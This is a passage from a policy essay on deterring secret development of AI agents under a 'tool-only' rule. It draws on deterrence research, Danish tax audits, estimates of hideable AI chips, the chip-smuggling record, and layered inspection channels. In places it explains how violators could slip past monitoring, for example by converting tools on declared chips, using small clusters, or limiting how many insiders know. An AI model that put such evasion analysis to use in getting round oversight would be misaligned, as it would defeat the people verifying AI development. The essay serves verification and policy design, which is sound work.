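Criminologists have found a wider gap than that. Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in 2013, and the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarises him as finding that the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin discards much of the older research. Studies from the 1960s and 1970s compared crime rates and punishments across American states, but they could not show whether punishment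 had reduced crime or crime had changed punishment. They also did not separate deterrence from the effect of keeping people in prison, where they can't commit crimes outside.

He puts more trust in five studies of imprisonment. One examined California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction, though the cost of the extra imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect. Two studies of young people who had just become old enough to be tried in adult court found no convincing drop in offending, even though punishment becomes much more likely and more severe at that age.

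The fifth study, a randomised trial, supports the opposite conclusion. People who owed court fines paid them when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay. Nagin takes this as a reminder that certainty deters only if something unpleasant follows. The consequence doesn't have to be drastic, but it has to be unpleasant enough that people want to avoid it.

He argues that certainty matters because much of the harm to an offender comes from getting caught at all. A person who is arrested can lose friends, standing and a job, whatever the judge decides later. He therefore refines the old principle to say that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the certainty or severity of the punishment that follows.

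There is less evidence on the speed of punishment. Tyler (2024) ranks it after certainty and before severity. Nagin is more doubtful, noting that researchers have paid speed little attention, partly because it is hard to measure, and that a rational offender might even prefer to get a prison term over with.

Penalties may still matter despite these findings. Most of the studies looked at adding years to sentences that were already long, and Nagin thinks each further year deters less than the one before. A tool-only rule would start with no penalties, so the first serious one should make the most difference.

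### The Danish tax experiment

Criminologists can seldom set the chance of detection themselves, but Danish tax officials did something close to it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. In the first year, the officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. They told some recipients that the chance of an audit was 50% and others that an audit was certain.

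People whom the officials had audited voluntarily reported substantially more income the next year, and so did people who received a letter. According to the 2010 working paper by Kleven and colleagues, the effect of the letters grew with the probability stated in them, as one would expect from the threshold formula. Since the officials chose the recipients at random, the difference is hard to explain by anything except the threat.

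The experiment also showed that people evaded almost no tax on income that an employer or a bank had already reported to the authorities, but a good deal on income that only they reported. The same person, with the same conscience, faced near-certain detection for hiding the first kind of income and a small risk for hiding the second. Kleven and colleagues conclude that a standard model of rational evasion can explain all their results once it separates the two kinds.

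Under a tool-only rule, suppliers of chips and electricity could report hidden training, much as employers report salaries. Conversion is closer to self-reported income. If developers behave like Danish taxpayers, supplier reports would push them away from hidden training and towards conversion.

The experiment is limited evidence about deterring secret agent development, because the taxpayers risked modest sums and already believed that the tax office could audit them and collect what they owed. Nobody has shown that inspectors could audit a data centre for agents nearly as reliably.

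### The chance the violator believes in

The Danish letters changed what people expected without giving the tax office new powers of detection. A violator decides based on its own estimate of p, so the true value matters only to the extent that it affects that estimate.

If a company would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the threshold for deterrence is a 50% chance of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch it 70% of the time, but it believes the figure is 40%. It cheats and probably gets caught, so deterrence has failed even though the inspectors are effective. If they would catch it only 30% of the time but it believes the figure is 60%, it complies.

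Experience changes how likely people think detection is, and it can weaken deterrence. Audits made Danish taxpayers more careful. But offenders who avoid capture come to see the risk as lower, and experienced offenders think it is lower than novices do, according to passages from Nagin's 2013 review that the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022) quotes. A developer that gets away with one small conversion may therefore be harder to deter from a larger one. Beliefs can also change little when the real risk changes. In one of the studies of young Americans, the perceived chance of jail for stealing a car rose by only 5.2 percentage points when they became subject to the adult courts.

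The threshold applies even if violators don't calculate it. In another version of the game by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, people in a large population copy whoever seems to be doing better. Violators do better on average exactly when the chance of getting caught is below G / (G + L), so cheating spreads below the threshold and shrinks above it. The model assumes that people can see how others have fared, which may not be true of covert projects. Companies would hear about rivals that got caught but rarely about those that didn't, which should make detection look more likely than it is, at least to a company that hasn't tried cheating.

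Inspectors have a harder job when developers disagree about the risk of getting caught. If ten companies face the same odds and the same stakes, the ones that cheat will tend to be those that most underestimate the risk. To deter all ten, inspectors have to convince even the most optimistic company.

A secret detection method can catch violators but can't deter them, and revealing how it works makes it easier to evade. One compromise would be to hire a team to hide agents in working data centres, let the inspectors search for them, and publish the success rate without the methods. If the inspectors found eight out of ten, developers would have a reason to believe that the chance of detection, p, is high. If they found two, publishing the result would show potential violators that the risk was small, so the agency would be tempted to withhold it.

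### From people to companies and states

All this evidence comes from individuals, such as taxpayers, people who owed fines and people with criminal records. Applying it to companies or governments is an inference, which is much safer for companies than for governments.

Executives can lose their jobs, their reputations and sometimes their freedom, so the fear of getting caught should deter them much as it deters anyone else. Harsher penalties might deter them more than they deter street criminals. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, says that harsher sentences fail to deter partly because criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes, but an AI company has lawyers who know the sanctions in detail.

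A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a start-up worth $5 billion could gain $10 billion from a secret agent. With a 30% chance of detection, it would have to face a loss of more than $23 billion to be deterred, which no court could collect from it. If it can lose at most $5 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 67%. Aguirre's proposal to make executives personally liable would help, because executives who face prison have more to fear than the company's bankruptcy.

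The evidence applies much less directly to states. There are few of them, they rarely face the same choice twice, and no police force can arrest them. Most work on states consists of models. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) traces how game theorists moved on to agreements such as the INF Treaty and to the perceived failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) looks for a rational way to divide inspection effort among states under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government can use such models to predict how a rational opponent would respond to a given inspection plan, but not to learn whether the opponent's leaders will be rational in that sense, or how they weigh a gain in power against a loss in trade.

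How much a state loses when it is caught depends on how other states respond, and they may be willing to do very little. The Soviet Union built its radar at Krasnoyarsk in the open, where satellites were bound to notice it eventually. One case can't establish much, and Soviet leaders may have expected to talk their way out of it, but it is consistent with a violator that expected to lose little if caught. If a government expects a secret AI agent to draw only a diplomatic complaint, and expects the complaint to hurt it a tenth as much as the agent would help it, deterring it would take a 91% chance of detection.

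## How much secret development monitoring could find

Nobody knows how likely inspectors would be to detect a secretly developed AI agent, because no government has searched for one under a treaty. The closest evidence concerns AI chips. Two groups have estimated how many chips a country could hide from an international agreement, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many chips smugglers moved into China in breach of American export controls. This work is about computing power or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), not a tool-only rule. It helps in judging hidden training, but much less in judging conversion and retention, which can happen on a few chips or on chips that inspectors already know about.

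### How many chips a country could hide

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a team of forecasters under Daniel Kokotajlo. They recommend Plan A, in which the United States and China move their AI chips into data centres that each side can inspect, and delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A permits agents, and the forecasters expect companies to run vast numbers of them. But they also assume that each government will cheat if it can, so they tried to estimate how much cheating could go undetected.

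Most AI chips sit in data centres that are hard to hide, because the largest use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, and TSMC, which makes them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the scenario's team expects this search to locate 98.5% of existing chips.

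The project's own analysis of covert projects gives a range. It supposes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, while the United States carries out its side of the plan competently too. China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence of a violation. The authors think it 80% likely that the true figure lies in that range. In the branch of the scenario where China goes ahead, its covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029. With that total, the various estimates come to:

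| Plan A estimate | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that inspectors fail to locate | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Diverted chips, top of the range | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Diverted chips, median | About 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Diverted chips, bottom of the range | 0.1% | 200,000 |

These figures are shares of the world's chips, not chances of detection. Inspectors who locate 98.5% of all chips might have no idea where the rest are, or they might find them quite easily by their power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so half a million would need about 350 megawatts before cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real figure would be lower.

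The scenario contains something closer to a detection estimate, in a passage a reader quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog. To win, a covert project must stay undetected and make fast enough progress, and the authors put the chance of both at less than 10%. That estimate could hold even if inspectors missed most such projects. A project with a 15% chance of progressing fast enough and a 60% chance of staying hidden would have a 9% chance of winning. The authors do think a project this size would very likely be detected, though they are more confident if they can assume future technology such as better lie detectors. The reader who quoted the passage wasn't reassured, because China might sign the agreement and cheat anyway, content that the agreement had slowed America down.

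According to Alexander, the authors calculate that the hidden chips would need more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo explains why in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. AI progress depends heavily on computing power, and the open projects would have hundreds of times more of it, so a covert project could not keep up. He says that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence within two years should expect the open projects to get there within a few months.

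His argument is a good one for Plan A, but it depends on the open projects doing the same kind of work as the hidden one. Under a tool-only rule, the open projects would be building tools, so no lawful agent would be ahead of the secret one. The team more or less accepted this point when a commenter suggested dismantling the AI chip supply chain altogether. It replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips confers little advantage under Plan A but might confer one in a world that had stopped AI development. The "decade" figure should therefore be applied only to Plan A.

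A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, has made a rougher guess. He thinks inspectors under such an agreement would miss somewhere between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, but he says nobody really knows. Some owners would hide their chips before the agreement began. Somebody could also buy up gaming hardware and adapt it, though he thinks inspectors would probably notice. The number should fall as hidden chips wear out, but he knows of no good estimate of how long they last.

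His guess rests on the strong political assumption that world leaders have come to fear superintelligence enough to accept very intrusive inspections and to threaten force against anyone who refuses them. Leaders who worry about agents but also want the money from tools would probably accept only less intrusive inspections. The guess is also vaguer than it looks. By Epoch's figures, the world had roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 10,000 to 500,000 would have been 0.05% to 2.3% of the total, which is wide enough to include Plan A's whole range.

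Both groups are more confident about monitoring future chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the special memory these chips need. MIRI suggests that inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count components at each stage of production and check that defective parts are actually discarded. The researcher expects this to catch effectively all new chips, but notes that China is developing its own supply chain.

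Training a large model in secret on ordinary computers would be hard. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and even that run used AI chips. *Plan A* estimates that training one leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5–10% of all those in the world, and no government could recruit that many in secret.

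### What the smuggling record shows

American export controls are the best real-world test of whether anyone can track AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the restrictions. Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and investigative journalism, which covered nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the median is right, public allegations covered about 45% of the smuggling.

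That 45% is less certain than it sounds. Epoch warns that the 300,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum, because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. The visible share of the smuggling was under a fifth if the true total was at the top of Epoch's range, and nearly all of it if the total was at the bottom.

Epoch also had to assume a detection rate to get its total. For the part of the estimate that follows chips as they leave legal channels, it used a median of 25%, influenced by evidence on tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considered rates from 10% to 80%, though a footnote puts the upper limit at 60%. Because the total depends partly on the assumed rate, the study can't show how good detection was.

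Epoch partly checked its estimate by making a second one from the Chinese end, multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the second method allows a single dealer to sell anything from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, so it would have been consistent with a wide range of first estimates. An earlier estimate by an analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, was 452,000, which would raise the visible share to about two-thirds.

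The visible cases are also very uneven. Two of them make up almost 90% of the total in Epoch's list:

- Prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch counts this as about 141,000 H100-equivalents.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, though it allows that none of them may have gone to China.

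Without those two cases, the public would have known of about 30,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the median estimate. With this kind of detection, investigators may know of almost nothing for years, and then one indictment exposes a large part of the traffic.

Detection also tends to come late. Epoch points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a smuggler once can reveal years of earlier shipments. That helps with estimating a total but is less useful to a government trying to stop the chips from arriving. Officials may have known sooner than the public did. The Commerce Department had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company long before the indictment appeared. Even an on-site inspection may not be enough. One broker's $120 million order was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch still lists its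 2,400 chips among those that reached the Chinese market.

A treaty should do better than this in some ways. American investigators couldn't inspect Chinese data centres, and selling the chips inside China was legal. Many smuggled chips are presumably in ordinary Chinese data centres, where treaty inspectors could count them. But smugglers want customers, and journalists found many smugglers by looking at online shops. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. A state that diverted chips for its own secret project would have no reason to advertise, and Epoch says journalists have much more trouble learning about schemes that stay entirely inside one organisation.

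The record makes Plan A's figure look optimistic. Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's computing power at the time, twice the share that Plan A's inspectors would miss. The record doesn't refute the figure, because Plan A assumes a government that takes the problem seriously and a search that covers both countries, and neither existed in 2025.

### Several channels at once

Because every method misses something, verification researchers combine them. Baker and colleagues at RAND describe six largely independent approaches to verifying rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblower programmes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) also favours layers of checks, so that a state that defeats one still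 risks being caught by the others.

Independent monitoring channels can make detection much more likely. Suppose three channels each have a 30% chance of revealing a secret project. If they are independent, the project has a 34% chance of escaping all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the chance of detection is 66%. If the same precautions defeat all three, the second and third channels add nothing and the chance stays at 30%. A company that is deterred only when the chance of detection reaches 50% would comply in the first case and cheat in the second.

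Real channels probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose half of all secret projects are careless, and each channel has a 60% chance of catching them, while the other half are careful enough that no channel catches them. Each channel still catches 30% of projects on average. But the three together catch 94% of the careless projects and none of the careful ones, which is 47% overall. Adding more channels like these would never raise the total above 50%. To do better, inspectors would need a channel with at least some chance of catching careful projects.

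Extra channels also bring more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags 5% of honest sites, 14% of honest sites will set off at least one alarm. Inspectors could wait until two channels agree, which cuts false alarms to 0.7%, but even with independent channels it cuts detection from 66% to 22%. A sensible inspectorate would probably treat one alarm as a reason to look harder and two as grounds for an accusation. The 66% is then the chance that inspectors start asking questions, and what follows depends on whether they have the right to inspect the site.

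Whether the channels are independent depends a good deal on who is cheating. A company can mislead its chip supplier without having any hold over its own engineers. A state's security service can vet the staff, guard the site and feed foreign intelligence agencies false information, so one competent organisation may weaken several channels together. The mix of useful channels also changes with the violation:

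| Channel | Hidden training | Conversion | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and factory checks | Can reveal missing chips | No help, since the chips are declared | Little help if the agent needs few chips |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Can reveal a large site | No help, since the site is known | Little help |
| Devices on declared chips | Can't reach hidden chips | Might reveal unusual use | Might reveal it if the agent runs on declared chips |
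| Insiders | Can reveal it if enough people know | Can reveal it, but few people may know | Same as for conversion |

A design with six layers may therefore have three or four that help detect hidden training and only two that help detect conversion. If each of those two catches 30% of conversions, the same invented figure as before, together they would catch 51% if they work independently, and less if they tend to fail together.

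### Violations that need few chips

Even if Plan A's inspections work as well as hoped, they could miss hundreds of secret AI agents. Inspectors would fail to locate 1.5% of chips, which would be 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029. By Aguirre's figures, a serious covert agent might run on 100 to 10,000 chips, so the undetected chips could run 300 agents even at the upper figure. The low end of the project's range, 200,000 undetected chips, could run 20, and MIRI's most optimistic guess still leaves enough chips for one.

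Agreements on superintelligence can tolerate this because their designers think a few thousand chips will be too few to be dangerous for a long time. A tool-only rule would forbid every one of those agents. Not all of them would be significant violations, but the estimates don't help inspectors find the ones that are.

Research needs even less hardware than running a large agent. MIRI reports a study which found that teams developed and tested about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took less than 10^22 FLOP for all their experiments. The researcher concludes that even thorough controls on chips would block only about a third of such progress. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly what a few electric ovens use, so neither a satellite nor an electricity meter would distinguish them from an ordinary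 office.

This is probably the most discouraging number in the literature for a tool-only rule. The study looked at AI innovations generally, not at methods for building agents. But if agent methods are similar, a small group could use hardware that no chip register would cover to work out how to turn a permitted tool into a much better agent, and later run the result on a larger, declared system.

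The figure may overstate the problem. It counts all innovations equally, and an idea that works on 16 chips often has to be retested at a much larger scale before anyone can rely on it. Under MIRI's proposal, developers would report any training run above 10^22 FLOP along with its code, and inspectors would check, probably automatically, that the code used only approved methods. They would then find a new method when somebody tried to scale it up on monitored chips.

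Commenters on AI Futures Project's scenario had the same disagreement. One thought researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case restrictions on giant data centres wouldn't save anybody. Another replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Both claims could be compatible with MIRI's two-thirds figure, since most ideas could take little compute to find while most of the gain comes from the few that need large machines. Someone who believes this can rely more on counting chips. But the 90% is a commenter's figure, and it concerns progress in general, whereas converting an existing tool into an agent doesn't require a breakthrough at any scale.

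### Violations on declared chips

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. If a company converts a tool into an agent on its own registered servers, those chips still count as a success in Plan A's 98.5%, because inspectors know where they are.

Both groups have plans for checking how owners use declared chips. MIRI's options range from inspectors making sure that the chips are switched off, which is technically easy but makes them useless, to chips that classify their own work. Such chips would let owners carry on as usual, but engineers would need years to develop them and make them secure. Alexander expects the monitoring technology for Plan A to take one or two years to get ready. The cost would be low by the AI industry's standards. 80,000 Hours puts it at several billion dollars for the first set of equipment, and then perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each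 new data centre.

Neither plan is designed to detect what a tool-only rule forbids. MIRI's agreement would let people keep running today's models, including those that already work as agents, so retaining those agents would be legal. Its check on training code would miss a tool that was converted into an agent without training. Plan A would publish what happens in the data centres where companies do research but keep the data centres that serve customers private. A converted tool would be hardest to detect in the customer data centres, among millions of legitimate requests.

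Kokotajlo describes how weaker inspection could fail even in a research centre. If government auditors come once a month, the staff can do as they like between visits. Permanent auditors may see only part of the site, be too few, or know too little. A company could claim to be doing harmless safety research while training something dangerous, and only an expert would notice. He proposes publishing research logs as the work happens, so that rival companies and foreign governments, who have the knowledge and the motive, can look for anything suspicious.

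Publishing might work well against a company that trains an agent openly on a research cluster and calls it a tool. It can't work the same way for customers, since few people would accept having their AI conversations put on a website. A tool-only rule would need some way to check how customers use AI systems without reading their conversations, and Kokotajlo lists privacy-preserving auditing among the things engineers still have to build.

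None of these plans includes an estimate of how often inspectors would catch a conversion. Any figure would be a guess, but it should be much lower than the figure for catching a large hidden training run, because there are fewer kinds of evidence and most of that evidence has innocent explanations. Test searches for planted agents would give a better estimate than further modelling of chip supplies.

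### People who know

The people who build a secret AI agent can reveal it. Insider reports depend less on hardware than any other source of evidence, so they are the only source that works in much the same way for all three violations. Insiders can also remove much of the ambiguity that causes false alarms, such as when an engineer explains that a "customer support tool" is really planning the company's research.

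How well the channel works depends mostly on how many people know. Suppose each of them has a 1% chance of reporting the project, independently of the rest:

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 87% |
| 500 | 99% |

The 1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, since a project that selects loyal people and frightens them makes all of them less likely to talk. But larger projects are probably still harder to keep secret. A large hidden training run needs chip buyers, electricians, data centre staff and researchers, and it would be hard to keep all of them quiet for years, whereas converting a tool into an agent may take five people a weekend.

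Companies and governments can also limit how many people know a project's purpose. An electrician wiring a building doesn't know what its computers will do, and an engineer improving a planning module may think it is for a permitted product. Only people who understand the purpose belong in the table, and there may be far fewer of them than people on the payroll.

Few people could lead such a project, which also helps inspectors. MIRI puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, and says the number critical to the most advanced work is commonly believed to be in the hundreds. The researcher guesses that if the top 500 stopped, progress in algorithms at the frontier would fall to about a third of its present rate. Tracking what 500 people are working on seems much more feasible than tracking every 16-chip cluster, but it is more intrusive for those people and would miss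 a project run by anyone else. Tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and converting a tool into an agent doesn't obviously require one of the best 500.

Governments could encourage insiders to come forward by protecting whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution. They could also station auditors inside companies. MIRI suggests that the United States and China each do this permanently at companies that used to do advanced AI research, giving the auditors enough access to see whether the company has really switched from research to products. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does something similar, with at least two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. Auditors would hear gossip, notice who has stopped coming to meetings, and give a worried employee someone to talk to.

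All this works better in a company than in a secret state project, where foreign spies may have to replace whistleblowers. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thought it over 70% likely that espionage would uncover a covert project. He gave no calculation, and he was imagining a world where governments feared AI so much that they had destroyed their own chip-making equipment. His figure is best treated as an informed guess about a large project.

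Insiders may also become less useful as AI improves. MIRI's researcher was hopeful partly because people still did most AI research when he wrote, and he expected verification to get harder once AI systems could do that research themselves. That shift has already begun. A company that secretly kept a capable agent could have it write the code, run the experiments and improve its successor, so that only two or three executives would need to know.

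## How the worth of a secret agent moves the threshold

The more a violator expects to gain from a secret agent, the more reliable detection has to be. Suppose a violator loses 10 if caught (all numbers here are invented). The chance of detection needed for each gain is G / (G + L), where G is the gain and L is the loss. The last column shows how many independent monitoring channels inspectors would need if each had a 30% chance of revealing the violation.

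| Gain if undetected | Chance of detection needed | Share of violations that may escape | Channels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 91% | 1 in 11 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 101 | 13 |

If each of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues describe had a 30% chance of detecting a violator, together they would have an 88% chance, which is just too low to deter a violator with a gain of 100. Reaching 99% would take thirteen such channels, which would be hard to find, and their false alarms would be an even bigger problem. If each channel wrongly flagged 5% of honest sites, about half of all honest sites would set off an alarm. If some violators are careful enough to defeat every channel, no number of channels would reach 99%.

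Published guesses about detection don't come close to that figure either. The most optimistic guess for a large covert project was a 70% chance that spies would uncover it, which would deter the project if the gain were no more than 2.3 times the loss. At the 25% that analysts assumed for chip smuggling, deterrence would work only if the gain were less than a third of the loss.

Developing an agent that gave its owner lasting dominance would be even harder to deter, because the agent would also protect its owner from punishment. Discovery would matter only if it came before the agent succeeded. Governments could try to keep the threshold at 50% by raising the penalty to match the gain, but a gain of 1,000 would then require a loss of 1,000, and few penalties short of war are that large. So if one secret agent could bring lasting dominance, almost no realistic level of monitoring would make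 the threat of punishment enough to deter a violator.

### Whether a small lead could become decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that superintelligence could give a state an enormous military advantage. They distinguish two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals while their nuclear weapons still worked, for example by using a cyberweapon to destroy a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also neutralise those nuclear weapons, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that stopped any retaliation. They expect superintelligence to matter more than any single new weapon because they think it could speed up all military research.

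A small lead could grow that large if agents do AI research. Suppose a secret agent lets its owner work ten times as fast (an invented figure) as rivals who have only people and tools. In three months the owner would do research that would take the rivals 30 months, and some of it would produce better agents. In an open race, the rivals would get similar agents a few months later and speed up as well. Under a tool-only rule, the rivals who obeyed would have no agents and could not catch up for as long as the violation stayed secret. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A would permit agents but prohibit rapid "intelligence explosions", in which automated research makes AI improve much faster than it has in the past.

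But an agent can't speed up everything. It could speed up the design of a sensor that finds submarines, but finding every submarine in the Pacific would still mean making thousands of sensors and putting them in the water, where other navies may notice. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect a country's power to depend on how many AI chips it has as well as how capable its AI is, and a covert project has few chips. A strategic monopoly would also have to work the first time. Nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's entire nuclear force, and a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

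The United States had the world's only nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949, but it didn't turn them into lasting dominance. This precedent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union was free to build its own bomb and did so as fast as it could.

Other people doubt that such capable AI is close. The blogger Zvi reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the loudest objection to the plan is that superintelligence isn't coming any time soon, so there is no reason to sacrifice much to slow it down. Some of these sceptics point out that AI was supposed to replace radiologists and didn't. Most of this argument concerns superintelligence, and an agent that broke a tool-only rule might fall far short of it. There would still be a financial reward for building an agent that was merely very good at office work.

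Nobody can yet settle whether a secret agent would give its owner a strategic monopoly. That seems to require several uncertain steps in a row: the agent has to speed up research a great deal, it has to do so on few chips, its owner has to build the resulting weapons without anyone noticing, and the weapons have to work. If each step independently had an even chance, the chance of all four would be about 6%. A 6% chance of a prize worth 1,000 is worth about 60, so if getting caught means a loss of 10, it still takes an 86% chance of detection to deter someone who reasons this way. A violator can therefore be hard to deter even if they think lasting dominance is unlikely.

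Real leaders may value a secret agent less than this arithmetic implies. A government that already feels secure might not think world domination is a hundred times better than a modest advantage, and it might well fear that pursuing domination would start a war. Companies have less to gain than states. A company might make large profits from a secret agent but is unlikely to gain a strategic monopoly, because its own government could seize the agent.

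The states that join an agreement are also unlikely to be the ones that expect the most from cheating. Daley argues that a country has no reason to accept monitoring if it thinks it is ahead and that its lead will be decisive. He is writing about an agreement to declare large training runs, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a rule that forbids agents. If both sides sign, they probably don't expect a small lead to last. But he points out that those expectations can change as AI improves. One impressive laboratory result could persuade a government that a secret agent is worth ten times what it thought when it signed, and inspections that were enough to deter it a week earlier would no longer be enough.

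### What tools and free agents already provide

A secret agent is worth only what it adds to what its owner could have without it. Suppose an agent would be worth 100 to a company with no AI, but skilled staff with permitted tools could get 70 of that legally. The gain from cheating is then 30, and with a loss of 10 the threshold falls from 91% to 75%. If better tools raised the legal share to 90, the gain would be 10 and the threshold 50%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that a government could make its inspectors' job easier by helping developers build very good tools. Better tools would help most with work where a person can readily check a tool's answer and act on it, and least where an agent's advantage is that it can work all night without a person.

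The other baseline is the agents that anyone can already download. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the trained model so that other people can run it on their own computers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks that made the AI company Anthropic's revenue grow fast. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 took security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

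A tool-only rule could forbid people to run freely downloadable agents, but it couldn't recall the copies already downloaded. A rival that suspected cheating, or was already cheating, could have one of these agents running almost immediately. The owner of a secret agent would then be ahead of that rival only to the extent that the secret agent was better than the free one.

That margin is currently small. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. On the index behind this estimate, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and the closed GPT-5.5 came out three days apart in April 2026 and scored 151.6 and 158.2. Their uncertainty ranges overlap.

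The four-month figure may be too low, particularly for the skills that matter in a covert project. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to the four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months. But some testers may run open models through outside companies that serve them badly, which would make the gap on private tests look too large. A lag of four to eight months seems a fair estimate.

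An agent a few months ahead of free agents is worth much less than the only agent in the world. But free agents make a different violation more tempting. In the earlier example, an agent is worth 100 and legal tools provide 70. Suppose a downloaded agent provides 90. A company that secretly runs the download gains 20 without developing anything, and deterring it takes a 67% chance of detection. Building its own agent would add only another 10. Open weights therefore reduce the reward for secretly developing an agent, but they give thousands of less ambitious companies an easy way to break the rule.

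The margin would also change once a rule took effect. If developers stopped releasing new open-weight agents, the free baseline would stop improving, and a covert project could slowly extend its lead. Suppose the project advanced at a fifth of today's pace, which is again an invented figure. If it started four months ahead, it would be 16 months ahead after five years. Permitted tools would also improve and might make up for much of the difference, but the old open-weight agents would become less and less useful against a new secret agent.

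### What the other parties keep

Wiesner's point that secret weapons matter more as legal arsenals shrink applies most strongly at zero. If every other country has disarmed, ten hidden warheads are the only nuclear weapons in the world. *Verification Challenges at Low Numbers* expects treaties to need significantly more verification at each step down, from about 1,000 warheads to hundreds and then to tens.

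The economist Thomas Schelling thought that a world with no nuclear weapons would be dangerous because whoever rebuilt the first few would be able to coerce everyone else or strike first. Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) quotes his description of such a world. A dozen or more countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice, and would have picked out one another's nuclear facilities as targets. Any crisis could set off a race to rebuild.

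The Carnegie Endowment (2010) questioned this premise, asking why equal forces should be destabilising at low numbers when they hadn't been at high ones. It noted that nobody had modelled the assumption properly, and also considered whether two countries might combine their small arsenals against a third. These are fair questions about a world where each power has a few hundred warheads. They are weaker objections at zero, where forces would be unequal because a successful cheat has some weapons and the others have none.

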